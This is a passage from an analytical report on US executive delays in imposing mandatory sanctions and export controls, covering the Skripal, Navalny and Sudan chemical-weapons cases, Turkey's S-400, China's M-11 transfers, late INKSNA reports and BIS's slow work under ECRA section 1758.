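- April 12: the Trump administration says it agrees that Russia is responsible
- August 6: Secretary of State Mike Pompeo makes the finding under the CBW Act
- August 27: the first round of sanctions takes effect
- November 6: the three months run out, and the State Department tells Congress that it cannot certify Russia's compliance
- March 29, 2019: Pompeo decides to impose the second round
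- August 1: President Trump signs Executive Order 13883, which gives Treasury its part in the work
- August 26: the second round takes effect

The official notice does not give the date when the 60 days for the finding began, but it can hardly have been later than April 12, when the administration publicly blamed Russia. Even counting from that date, the finding was due on June 11 and came 56 days late.

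According to CNN's *Lawmakers frustrated as US says Russia failed to meet chemical weapons deadline* (2018), Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked in a March letter whether Russia had violated the act. The White House did not respond, and his second letter, in July, forced the review. If his March letter counted as a formal request under the act, the President owed him a written report on the evidence by the end of May.

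BuzzFeed News' *Russia Chemical Weapons Act Sanctions Coming* (2018) quotes a State Department official who defended the pace when the finding came out: "These things are intrinsically complicated and hard." Tracing a nerve agent to a government is hard, but the administration had already expelled 60 Russian officials and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle over the same attack, so it evidently thought the evidence was good enough to act on.

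The argument over the second round was about what the law required. In August a senior State Department official told CNN that if Russia did not comply, the government would "have to consider whether to impose" more sanctions, much weaker wording than the act's "shall impose". Manisha Singh, an acting under secretary of state, was much firmer on September 14, when she told Royce's committee that the department was looking at "this November deadline" and planned "a very severe second round".

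In November, the department had no sanctions ready. Its spokeswoman said it was consulting Congress on next steps. Her deputy, Robert Palladino, had said the week before that "there is no timeline associated with these consultations". The Washington Examiner's *Trump team misses deadline for new round of Russia sanctions* (2018) describes the department's position as being that the act set a deadline for starting consultations, not for imposing sanctions. Royce called it "unacceptable" that the administration lacked even a timeline.

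The act's text partly supported the department, since it requires the President to impose the second round "after consultation with Congress" and sets no date for doing so. But Palladino's reading would let a President avoid a mandatory penalty by consulting indefinitely, which cannot be what Congress meant by giving Russia three months to comply. The members of Congress the department was consulting also wanted the sanctions immediately, and Singh had described November as the deadline for the sanctions themselves.

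Counted from November 6, Pompeo's decision was 143 days late and the sanctions were 293 days late. The 150-day gap is odd, since the consultation was presumably over by March. The department may have delayed partly because it did not want the act's full ban on bank loans. It waived most of that ban and relied on the August order for a narrower one, so it had to wait for the order. Political pressure also seems to have mattered. Akin Gump's *Second Round of U.S. Sanctions on Russia* (2019) describes a late July letter in which the committee's new Democratic chairman, Eliot Engel, and its senior Republican, Michael McCaul, urged Trump to impose the sanctions immediately. RFE/RL (2019) reported that Trump signed the order within days of the letter.

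The eventual sanctions were mild. The United States would oppose development loans to Russia and refuse most licenses to export goods useful for chemical or biological weapons to Russian state-owned companies. American banks could no longer make non-ruble loans to the Russian government or buy its new non-ruble bonds directly from it. They could still trade those bonds with other investors and deal with Russian state companies. Because the ban covered only bonds issued after it took effect, the delay gave Moscow 293 more days to sell dollar bonds to American banks.

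### The Navalny poisoning, 2020–2021

The opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight to Moscow on August 20, 2020. He was treated in Germany, whose government announced on September 2 that it had unequivocal evidence of a Novichok nerve agent. The European Union imposed sanctions in October. The Trump administration left office in January 2021 without making a finding. Secretary of State Antony Blinken made the finding on March 2, 41 days into the Biden administration. If the 60 days began with the German announcement, the finding was 121 days late, and most of that delay occurred under the Trump administration.

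The second round was Biden's responsibility alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia* (2021) says it was due in early June; three months from the finding is June 2. Biden had still not imposed the sanctions when he met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva on June 16. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Republicans Rip Biden for Delaying Sanctions on Putin Regime*, McCaul and Senator Jim Risch, the senior Republicans on the two foreign affairs committees, wrote to Biden that the delay seemed "part of a larger pattern to avoid confronting the Putin regime" before the summit.

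The timing fits their suspicion, though it doesn't prove it. After the meeting Biden spoke of a "genuine prospect" of much better relations, and imposing sanctions two weeks earlier would not have helped improve them. But the summit alone cannot explain why he then waited another two months. The State Department's *Imposition of Additional Sanctions on Russia* (2021) dates the decision to August 20, exactly a year after the poisoning, and the sanctions took effect on September 7. The decision was 79 days late and the sanctions were 97 days late.

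Much of the package repeated measures already in force. The limits on bank lending matched those of 2019 word for word, and the United States had opposed development loans to Russia since that year. The new measures were a ban on permits to import Russian guns and ammunition, and a policy of refusing most licenses for goods with missile or nuclear uses and for sales to Russian commercial buyers. Russia gained little from the delay except avoiding a public rebuke at the time of the summit.

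### Sudan, 2025–2026

The longest and most recent delay concerns Sudan. On April 24, 2025, the State Department found that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The department has not said where or exactly when. *US sanctions Sudan for chemical weapons*, an article on the Justice Info website, reports that France 24 investigated the army's dropping of two barrels of chlorine near an oil refinery in September 2024. Sudan's government denies using chemical weapons.

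The act required the first round of sanctions "forthwith". The department told Congress of its finding on May 22, four weeks after making it. In *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*, its spokesperson, Bruce (2025), promised sanctions after a 15-day notification period. The act requires that notice for a waiver, not for the sanctions themselves, and the department was waiving parts of the package. June 6, the expected date, passed without sanctions. On June 12 a spokesperson told the Sudan Tribune that they would begin once the Federal Register printed the notice (*US official says Sudan sanctions to take effect in coming days*, 2025). The Federal Register published the State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025) on June 27, 64 days after the finding, and most of that time went on paperwork the department controlled.

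Sudan then had until July 24, 2025, to meet the act's three conditions. Descartes Visual Compliance's *Export Compliance Regulations Update* (2026) quotes a government notice that dates the decision to impose the second round to June 23, 2026, eleven months after that deadline. The quoted summary gives no reason for the gap. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), the department announced the measures three days after the decision. They took effect on July 20.

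| Case | Finding | Three months end | Decision to impose second round | Second round in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skripal | August 6, 2018 | November 6, 2018 | March 29, 2019 (143 days late) | August 26, 2019 (293 days late) |
| Navalny | March 2, 2021 | June 2, 2021 | August 20, 2021 (79 days late) | September 7, 2021 (97 days late) |
| Sudan | April 24, 2025 | July 24, 2025 | June 23, 2026 (334 days late) | July 20, 2026 (361 days late) |

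Washington spent part of that year pressing both sides in Sudan to accept a three-month humanitarian truce. Judging only by the timing, it may have delayed the sanctions to keep the army talking. If so, the delay achieved nothing, because the talks failed.

*U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports the Sudanese foreign ministry's claim that it invited American experts to investigate on site and received no reply. Accepting inspections would have helped Sudan avoid the second round of sanctions, but the act calls for impartial international observers or some other reliable check. In July 2026, the American ambassador to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspection body, asked Sudan to give that body "unhindered, transparent access".

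The measures on Sudan reach further than those on Russia did. Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan* (2026) lists opposition to international loans, a bar on Sudanese state airlines flying to or from the United States, and an export ban. The ban covers only items on the Commerce Control List, with a presumption that Commerce will refuse a license for most goods on the list.

North Korea's case drew much less attention. On February 22, 2018, the department found that North Korea's government had used a nerve agent to kill Kim Jong Nam, its leader's half-brother, in Malaysia. In August, the law firm Covington (2018) noted that the administration had neither certified North Korea's compliance nor imposed the second round of sanctions, which was by then more than two months overdue. Existing sanctions already covered most of what the act could add, so few people had reason to complain.

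### Turkey's S-400 missiles and a finding made by Congress

Section 231 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 (CAATSA) has a trigger much like the CBW Act's provision on companies. The President "shall impose" at least five of twelve listed sanctions on anyone the President determines has knowingly engaged in a "significant transaction" with Russia's defense or intelligence sectors. The section took effect in January 2018 and sets no deadline for the determination.

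Turkey, a NATO ally, agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian air defense system, for about $2.5 billion. The first parts landed near Ankara on July 12, 2019. Five days later the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter program because it feared that the Russian radar would be used to learn how to track the plane. Pompeo said that the law required sanctions and that the administration would comply. But the administration made no determination in 2019 or for most of 2020.

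It could hardly argue that the purchase was not significant. In September 2018, less than a year after the first deliveries to China, the State Department had sanctioned the Chinese military's procurement arm under section 231 for buying Russian fighter jets and equipment for the same missile system.

Officials gave diplomatic reasons for the delay. Trump said that Turkey had been treated unfairly because the Obama administration had not sold it the American Patriot system on acceptable terms. Pompeo said in July 2019 that Washington's real aim was to keep the S-400 from becoming operational. On that view, holding sanctions in reserve gave Turkey a reason to leave the missiles in storage. Section 231 lets the President delay sanctions by certifying every 180 days that the buyer is substantially reducing its business with the Russian arms industry. Turkey was doing the opposite, so the administration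 could not truthfully certify this and instead delayed by not making the determination. Members of both parties objected that an ally had openly defied the law and that other customers for Russian weapons were watching.

The bet failed in October 2020, when Turkey test-fired the S-400. By then Congress had stopped waiting for a determination. Its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 declared that Turkey's acquisition of the system "shall constitute a significant transaction" under section 231 and gave the President 30 days from enactment to impose at least five sanctions on everyone who had knowingly taken part. The House passed the final bill on December 8 and the Senate on December 11, each by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. On December 14, 521 days after the first delivery, the State Department announced sanctions under section 231 itself.

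In those 521 days Turkey had received the system and shown that it worked. The department chose a narrow target for its sanctions, Turkey's defense procurement agency. It denied the agency American export licenses, large bank loans and Export-Import Bank support, and promised to oppose international loans that would benefit it. It also froze the American assets of the agency's president and three other officials.

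Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23 for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. The statutory finding therefore became law after the sanctions it was meant to force had already been imposed. The sanctions were announced three days after the Senate vote, and it's hard to believe the timing was a coincidence, since waiting would have meant acting under a finding and a deadline that Congress had set. The provision also barred the President from lifting the sanctions until he certified, among other things, that Turkey no longer possessed the S-400.

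This is the device Senator Packwood proposed for whaling in 1984, applied to a single transaction. It removes the judgment about what is "significant" and leaves the executive only to identify who took part and choose from the list of penalties. Its drawback is how much it requires of Congress, which needed 17 months and a must-pass bill with veto-proof majorities to make a single finding about a purchase that no one disputed.

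### China's M-11 missiles, 1990–2000

The missile sanctions law of 1990 distinguishes two grades of offense, based on the categories in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among supplier countries. Category I includes complete missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and Category II covers lesser components and technology. A foreign company that sells Category II items loses access to American missile-related goods for two years. A witness told senators in 1998 that a Category I sale "basically cuts off everything".

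The M-11 is a Chinese missile with a range of about 300 kilometers that can carry a nuclear warhead. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998), the record of a hearing, supplies most of this chronology through the testimony of Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's center on weapons proliferation, and Gary Milhollin, who directed a private research group on the subject:

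- 1990: American intelligence detects the transfer of a training M-11 and its launcher to Pakistan
- June 1991: President George H.W. Bush's administration imposes Category II sanctions on two Chinese companies
- March 1992: it lifts them, after China promises in writing to follow the regime's guidelines
- November 1992: China delivers 34 M-11s to Pakistan
- August 1993: the Clinton administration imposes sanctions again, for Category II items only
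- October 1994: it lifts them early, after another Chinese promise
- Autumn 1996: the intelligence agencies complete a finding of fact on the missile transfers to Pakistan
- June 1998: the State Department has still not decided whether to impose sanctions

The Justice Department's 1993 memo had covered this provision, and nobody in the administration openly claimed a right to withhold the finding. Officials instead said that their evidence of complete missiles did not meet the high standard required for such a heavy penalty. Oehler, who had recently retired, spoke of the 34 missiles as an established fact, and Milhollin called the 1996 finding "airtight".

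Milhollin also described where the process stopped. The National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, should have called a meeting for each agency to record its view. The State Department should then have prepared a memorandum for the under secretary who had the power to impose sanctions. Neither step happened, so the question never reached the under secretary and no official had to sign a refusal.

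Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, produced evidence that the White House also chose its wording carefully. A draft of the government's 1995 arms control report expressed concern about a "possible past transfer of M-11 missiles to Pakistan". The White House changed this to "possible past M-11 related transfers". According to Helms, every other agency had approved the original. The edit moved the sentence from Category I toward Category II, and the United States had already punished China for transfers in Category II. Helms somewhat overstated the significance of the edit, though, because the agencies' draft had also said "possible".

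The distinction mattered financially because the Chinese companies that made missiles also launched American commercial satellites, and Category I sanctions would have ended that business. Even the lighter sanctions of 1993 had threatened it, until Clinton decided that November that they did not cover satellites licensed by Commerce rather than State. His decision left the sanctions in place but allowed the most valuable trade to continue. The Bush administration had interpreted the same law as covering these satellites and held them back.

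Helms opened the hearing with Clinton's "fudge" remark of that April and said that such fudging was nowhere clearer than over the M-11. Clinton wasn't talking about the missiles, however. The Deseret News reported at the time that he was asking about 60 evangelical leaders at a private meeting to drop their support for a bill on religious persecution abroad. He learned only later that a reporter had been invited. Religion News Service's *Opposition stepped up to religious persecution measure* (1998) describes the White House effort against the same bill that week. Clinton's complaint covered laws on nuclear proliferation, human rights and drugs, and he spoke of pressure "in the bowels of the bureaucracy to fudge the finding". He singled out Russia, Iran and Cuba. Even so, officials faced the same temptation over the M-11.

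The United States never imposed sanctions for the complete missiles. On November 21, 2000, China said it had no intention of helping any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles and promised to publish export controls "as soon as possible" (Kan, 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). The same day, the State Department waived the penalties the law required for Chinese companies' past help to missile programs in Pakistan and Iran. China published the controls in August 2002, after the next administration had imposed new sanctions.

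Eight years of delay did bring some Chinese restraint as well as satellite launches. Oehler testified that China had delivered no complete missiles covered by the regime to any country since late 1992. But he added that China had turned to selling the technology to make them, which is easier to hide and arguably worse. By 1998, according to Milhollin, Chinese companies were helping Pakistan build its own M-11 factory.

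### New powers left waiting for a delegation, 2024

A sanctions law can also stall before anyone looks at evidence. On April 24, 2024, President Biden signed Public Law 118-50, which provided military aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan and included sanctions measures known as the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act. These measures assigned most of the new duties to the President, who had to delegate them before State and Treasury could carry them out.

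Some of the law's requirements had dates. The part on Iranian human rights abuses gave the President 90 days, until July 23, to determine whether Iran's supreme leader and certain other officials met the criteria for existing sanctions. The part on ports and refineries that handle Iranian oil required penalties starting October 21. The law set no date for the delegation.

The White House took almost five months to delegate the sanctions authority. McCaul had written the sanctions package and by then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the committee's *McCaul Calls Out Admin's Delay in Delegating Authority for Sanctions* (2024), he complained on September 16 that "while the administration dithered" Iran had sold ballistic missiles to Russia and China had kept buying Iranian oil. Weeks later, in a letter the committee published as *Chairman McCaul Calls on President Biden to Fully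 Enforce Mandatory 21st Century* (2024), he told Biden that the administration had still not named a single target under the act. He pointed out that Trump had delegated his CAATSA powers in less than two months.

McCaul cited no official explanation. The delay may simply reflect the time it takes to negotiate a memorandum that divides dozens of duties among departments, but five months is a long time when one of those duties is due in three. Without a delegation, the President is still obligated to perform the duties, but the officials who do the work cannot sign the result.

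The practical damage is harder to judge than McCaul suggested. Biden already had broad power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to sanction Iranians and their customers, and on September 10 his administration used older powers of this kind against Iran's national airline and others over the missile shipments to Russia. The delay let him keep choosing his targets under those powers, whereas the new law specified whom he had to penalize. The comparison with CAATSA also favors Trump less than it first appears, because he delegated section 231 promptly but Turkey still went unpunished over its missiles for 17 months.

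Congress can avoid this wait for delegation by giving a power directly to a department head, as ECRA does with the Secretary of Commerce. One part of Public Law 118-50 also does this, letting the Secretary of the Treasury cut off foreign banks tied to fentanyl trafficking from American transfers. Treasury still did not use the power until June 2025, when it acted against three Mexican financial institutions.

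## Reports and lists that must come first

Under some laws, officials cannot impose a penalty or control until they have completed a required report or list. They may know which company sold missile parts to Iran and still be unable to punish it because they have not finished the report that must name it. As long as the report is unfinished, the company avoids the penalty, just as it would if officials had decided to spare it.

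The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA) and section 1758 of ECRA, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, both require a preliminary step before the duty to act applies. But section 1758 leaves the Commerce Department other ways to control a product in the meantime.

### A report due every six months

Congress passed the first version of INKSNA in 2000 to cover Iran, then added Syria in 2005 and North Korea in 2006. The President must report to the two foreign affairs committees every March 14 and September 14. Each report must name every foreign person (including companies and governments) for whom there is "credible information" of a reportable transfer to or from one of the three countries. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2015) explains that most reportable items come from the control lists of four groups of supplier countries and from the Chemical Weapons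 Convention. Officials may add an unlisted item case by case if it could contribute materially to a weapons program.

The standard for naming someone is low. A 1999 House committee report described credible information as information sufficient for a reasonable person to see a "substantial possibility" that the transfer took place. Officials also need not judge what the buyer meant to do with the item, although most other nonproliferation laws require that judgment.

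INKSNA makes the report mandatory but leaves the penalty optional. Once the President has named someone, he may impose sanctions or send the committees a written justification for not doing so. He may not impose them if he finds any of the following:

- the person did not knowingly make the transfer
- the item did not materially help a weapons program
- the person's government belongs to a relevant supplier group, and the transfer followed that group's rules
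- that government has already imposed meaningful penalties

The sanctions bar the person from American government contracts, aid, arms sales and licensed exports, normally for two years.

The President therefore has wide discretion over whether to impose sanctions but cannot impose them before reporting. GAO calculated that with punctual reports, the government could impose sanctions between 6 and 12 months after it first received credible information. Congress evidently expected some reports to be late, since sanctions take effect within 90 days of a punctual report but on the same day as one that is more than 60 days overdue. This shortens the delay by three months at most, which does little to offset a report that is two years late.

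The President delegated authority under INKSNA to the State Department, where the Deputy Secretary makes the decisions. State was required to send Congress 18 reports for the years 2006 through 2014. It sent six, at intervals averaging 16 months. The latest arrived in December 2014, after the longest gap, 22 months. Each report covered a full calendar year instead of six months, and none covered any period after 2011.

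| Year State learned of the transfers | Sanctions took effect | Months after the end of that year | Persons sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | October 23, 2008 | 22 | 13 |
| 2007 | July 14, 2010 | 31 | 8 |
| 2008 | May 23, 2011 | 29 | 16 |
| 2009 | December 20, 2011 | 24 | 8 |
| 2010 | February 5, 2013 | 26 | 14 |
| 2011 | December 19, 2014 | 36 | 23 |

The lag averaged 28 months and was longer for anyone whose sale became known early in the year. When State sanctioned 23 persons in December 2014, it had known about them for 36 to 48 months. With a report every six months, it could have sanctioned at least some of them more than two years sooner.

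### Twelve steps and one hard case

GAO counted 12 steps between the first intelligence and a published sanction. Four interagency groups sift reports of suspicious sales throughout the year. After the year ends, a State office compiles the cases and adds what American diplomats have done about each one. Intelligence agencies then check the facts and decide whether the government can publish the names.

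The package then goes to Defense, Energy and Commerce, and the National Security Council calls for a meeting where the departments advise on each transfer. State's regional and technical bureaus review the results. The office drafts a memo with a recommendation for every case, and the Deputy Secretary's staff question other State offices, often in several rounds. The office can finish the report and send it to Congress only after the Deputy Secretary has decided every case from that year. The names appear in the Federal Register within days.

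The slowest stages were compiling the cases, arranging and holding the interagency meeting, and the Deputy Secretary's review. That review took more than a year for the December 2014 report.

State processed INKSNA cases in annual groups, which the statute does not require, so a single difficult case could hold back all the others. Thomas Melito, who led GAO's review, testified at a June 2015 House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that State acknowledged having finished some cases long before the report came out (*The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*, 2015). He thought State should release cases as it completed them. When GAO raised this with State officials, they were "quite resistant".

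State gave two reasons for using annual groups. Officials said the departments could clear annual groups faster and with less confusion than overlapping six-month groups. They also said unlisted items had to be handled in the right order, because a decision to make an item reportable applies only to later transfers. Order does matter, but it does not explain why the groups were annual, since State could have worked through six-month groups in order too.

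The annual groups also made the backlog harder to manage. State began a new draft every December whether or not it had finished the old ones, and in late 2014 its officials were working on three reports at once. Earlier, they had set aside the report on 2011 for four months to finish the one on 2010.

### The cost of the delay, and what changed after 2015

State officials told GAO that the threat of sanctions can be as effective as the sanctions themselves. While a report is in preparation, diplomats can warn the seller's government, which may stop the shipment or punish the seller. INKSNA encourages such contacts. Melito was confident that these contacts took place but thought a threat loses credibility when the penalty comes years later. He could not publicly discuss the evidence for State's view. GAO found that 17 of the 82 persons sanctioned since 2006 had received INKSNA sanctions more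 than once, so neither the threat nor the penalty had stopped everyone.

GAO's *Iran Sanctions* (2017) allows a rough comparison with sanctions that need no report. State and Treasury can penalize suppliers of Iran's missile program under an executive order, after a review much like the one for INKSNA. Between January 2016 and September 2017, they named 33 organizations and 25 individuals under that order. In the same period, State used INKSNA against suppliers of Iranian missiles 22 times, in reports covering 2013 and 2014, and sent Congress no report covering later years. GAO did not say how old the evidence was in the executive-order cases, but the figures suggest that the late reports did less harm where another power was available. Such powers often require a judgment about how the buyer will use the item, so they could not replace INKSNA in every case.

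In 2015, GAO recommended that State reconsider its process so that it could meet the six-month cycle and reduce delays in imposing sanctions. State agreed, but said it had to clear the backlog first. In 2017, it told GAO that it had shortened the Deputy Secretary's memo by grouping cases on which the departments already agreed. But it kept producing annual reports, and in 2019 it indicated that it would continue to do so. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

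GAO credited State with cutting the lag from as much as 36 months to between 18 and 20, but the dates of the reports do not support this. State issued its report covering 2013 in June 2016, 2014 in March 2017, 2015 in April 2018 and 2016 in May 2019. Each came 27 to 30 months after the end of the year it covered. State was issuing roughly one report a year, which kept the backlog from growing but did not clear it.

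The State Department's published notices make lateness hard to detect. *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026) announced sanctions, effective January 22, 2026, on six persons: a North Korean individual, the foreign affairs bureau of a North Korean science academy, and companies in China, Lebanon, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The notice ties the sanctions to the report that INKSNA requires, but does not give the period the report covered or the dates of the sales.

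Another round took effect on July 24, 2026. It covered nine organizations and 13 individuals, including Russia's ground forces, according to *Запрет на госзакупки* (2026) from the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG. The two rounds came six months apart, as the law provides, but State has not published enough to show whether the cases behind them were recent.

### Section 1758: a duty to identify, without a date

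Congress passed section 1758 in August 2018, when members of both parties worried that Chinese companies were acquiring sensitive American technology. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President "shall establish" and lead "a regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that existing lists of critical technologies do not cover. Under the same section, the Secretary of Commerce then "shall establish appropriate controls" on those technologies.

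Section 1758 sets no deadline for identifying the first technology or completing a list. A President who holds regular interagency meetings has arguably established the process even if the meetings identify very little. Commerce has no duty under the section to control a technology until the process identifies it, though it may use its general ECRA powers before then.

BIS started with a public notice in November 2018. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021) describes the notice as listing 14 broad categories with 45 examples. AI was one category, with 11 examples ranging from reinforcement learning and computer vision to AI chips. The notice imposed no controls. BIS used it to ask the public how to identify specific technologies and how restrictions would affect American leadership, and received 246 responses.

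BIS did not publish its notice on foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after Congress had ordered the executive branch to identify them. The notice contained no examples. BIS suggested that these technologies might be items already on the Commerce Control List that deserved stricter treatment, and asked the public to help define the term.

Rafaelof, a policy analyst on the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in a June 2021 paper that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". The paper carries a disclaimer that the Commission does not necessarily endorse its views, but people often quote the conclusion as a Commission finding.

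### BIS's defense

The bureau's acting head, Jeremy Pelter, replied at a Commission hearing that September, objecting first to the idea that BIS had left a list unfinished (Pelter, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*). He said BIS had never intended to create a separate list, because it would add new technologies to the existing Commerce Control List. The statute supports him on this point, since it requires a process and controls but no stand-alone list.

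He also said that BIS had controlled 37 emerging technologies since ECRA became law, 36 of them together with other countries through the supplier groups. Most of the 37 came from a single rule in June 2020, which added 24 chemicals used to make chemical weapons. *Emerging Technology Division*, the BIS web page that itemizes the controls, counts each chemical as a separate technology. Rafaelof noted that the controls in that rule did not appear to come from any of the 14 categories and that BIS had issued them as part of existing multilateral work.

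Pelter's best argument was about foreign availability, which section 1758 requires officials to consider. If a Chinese buyer can get the same product from a Dutch or Japanese company, an American ban costs American firms the sale without denying China the product. He gave the example of commercial satellites, which the United States put under its strict arms export rules in 1999 while other countries did not. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. The export rules may not explain the whole decline, but a BIS study attributed to them an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

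However, working through the supplier groups takes time, and exports can continue while the members negotiate. The 2018 notice included genetic engineering among its examples. BIS proposed a control on software for designing and building genetic sequences in November 2020, waited for the relevant supplier group to adopt it, and issued the final rule in October 2021, almost three years after the first notice.

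The one AI control on BIS's list expired in January 2023. BIS had introduced it in January 2020 as a temporary US control on software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. BIS renewed it twice while the government sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, but the members did not reach consensus.

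### One category instead of two

On May 23, 2022, in a proposed rule on four marine toxins, BIS announced that it would stop distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies and call both "Section 1758 technologies". Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* quotes BIS's explanation that sorting technologies into the two categories had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". The toxins were hard to classify because they occur in nature, so in one sense they already existed, but turning them into weapons would take new methods of synthesis and purification. BIS pointed out that ECRA neither requires it to define the two terms nor treats the categories differently.

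That is a fair reading of the law, and the distinction does seem to have wasted time. But by then BIS had identified 38 emerging technologies and no foundational ones, and merging the two categories also hid that gap. Representative McCaul feared that foundational technologies would now escape control. He said that in 2018 members of Congress had dropped a plan to screen American companies' joint ventures abroad in exchange for the export control provisions.

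At least by BIS's own count, the merger did not produce the faster pace the agency hoped for. BIS lists nine more controls after May 2022: four in August 2022, the four toxins in January 2023, and one in December 2024 on machines that make peptides automatically.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's list leaves out a much more important rule, so anyone who judges the program by the list alone will underrate it. In September 2024 the bureau imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking tools, technology for a new type of transistor, and equipment for printing metal parts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies*. The bureau cited section 1758 in the rule when it promised to seek the supplier groups' agreement afterward.

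In 2025 BIS described this work to GAO, which published the description as an appendix to a report on the bureau's workforce. BIS said that an Emerging Technology Steering Committee, with State, Defense and Energy as core members, leads the work, which draws on technical advisers and public comments. BIS had also sent Congress ten reports on section 1758 since 2018. The appendix does not assess whether BIS had identified enough technologies or done so quickly enough.

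More controls may be on the way. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that on June 4, 2026, the White House budget office received an interim final rule from BIS based on section 1758. In early December, the newest entry on BIS's list was still the peptide machines of 2024. The same web page now also lists 14 categories of critical and emerging technologies from a White House strategy of August 2026, including "super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". Like the 14 categories of 2018, these are subjects for attention and do not themselves require anyone to get a license.

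### The gap in foreign investment screening

Section 1758 also affects who must tell the government about a foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body led by Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. A companion law to ECRA made some CFIUS filings mandatory for the first time. A foreign investor must file for certain deals if the American company works with "critical technologies" that it would need a license to export to that investor. Technologies that officials identify under section 1758 count as critical. If officials have not identified a technology and no other control list covers it, an investor can usually buy into the company that makes it without notifying CFIUS.

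Treasury first ran a pilot program that covered 27 industries and brought in 114 transactions. In October 2020 it based the filing rule on the export control lists instead. That made the rule more precise but also made CFIUS more dependent on work that BIS had not finished.

Rafaelof illustrated the possible gap with an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that American AI startups drew just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. She thought clear definitions of AI technologies would likely have made filing mandatory for some of these deals. But the $17 billion includes money from investors in friendly countries, many of whom might not have needed an export license even if BIS had controlled the technology, so it doesn't measure the deals CFIUS missed.

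CFIUS can also review deals that nobody has reported. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not issued a control on robotics under section 1758. CFIUS could still intervene despite BIS's delay, but because of the delay its officials were more likely to have to find deals themselves.

### Workload, disagreement and political choice

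Officials at State and BIS described their task as unusually difficult, and the evidence partly supports this. State had to verify intelligence about foreign companies and coordinate four departments. BIS had to write precise technical limits for technologies whose uses were still unclear, with advice from research agencies that rarely deal with export controls. In its 2021 budget, BIS asked Congress for five more positions for this work.

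Workload does not explain why the delays lasted so long. State told GAO that the scope of reportable activity had grown, but GAO replied that the law's scope had not changed since 2006, while the reports were taking longer. The committee of outside experts that advises BIS on emerging technologies did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, 21 months after ECRA passed. By June 2021, BIS had not asked it for any reports on specific technologies.

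There is less evidence of disagreement between agencies. The interagency meeting was among the slowest stages of the INKSNA process, and State later saved time by grouping the cases everyone agreed on, which implies that others were in dispute. BIS said that having to sort technologies into categories caused delays. This suggests arguments over section 1758 too, but officials can find a definition difficult without disagreeing about it. Disagreement with foreign governments is much better documented, because it ended the control on imagery software.

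The best evidence of political choice comes from State's own officials, who told GAO that international negotiations and relations with the countries involved could delay INKSNA reports, particularly during internal approvals such as the Deputy Secretary's review. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the subcommittee's chairman, accused the administration of holding back the latest report to protect its nuclear talks with Iran. The timing lends some support to her accusation. The Deputy Secretary's review lasted more than a year and ended in December 2014, so it was under way within weeks of the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, if not before. When Ros-Lehtinen asked whether the talks had played a part, Melito said he could not comment in public.

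The Iran talks do not explain the whole pattern, however. State took 31 months to finish its report on 2007, and it did so more than three years before the interim agreement. Only three of the 23 persons it sanctioned in December 2014 were located in Iran, though others may have traded with Iran. Representative Ted Deutch, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that the government was still imposing sanctions under its other Iran programs. State also released the report while the talks were still going on.

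State more clearly chose to keep producing annual reports when the law required two a year. Melito said that GAO asked State several times whether it acknowledged breaking the law and never got "a clearly definitive answer". GAO also asked to meet with the offices of the Deputy Secretary and the sanctions coordinator, but State did not grant the meetings. When GAO asked whether Congress should change the six-month deadline, State officials said they preferred to leave the law as it was.

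BIS was more open about its choices under section 1758. It preferred controls that other countries would share, which ECRA's policy statement describes as the most effective. But the law allowed BIS to act without a supplier group's agreement, as it did for quantum computers in September 2024, after several partner countries had adopted similar controls.

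## Waivers and announced non-enforcement

An administration can openly decline to apply a mandatory law, whereas officials who miss a deadline or leave a report unfinished seldom admit to refusing anything. If Congress wrote a waiver into the statute, the President can use it and explain why. Otherwise, he can announce that the government will not enforce the law, at least for now. A company that relies on a waiver is acting lawfully because the waiver lifts the legal requirement, but a promise not to enforce leaves the requirement in place, and a later administration may not honor the promise.

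### What a waiver requires

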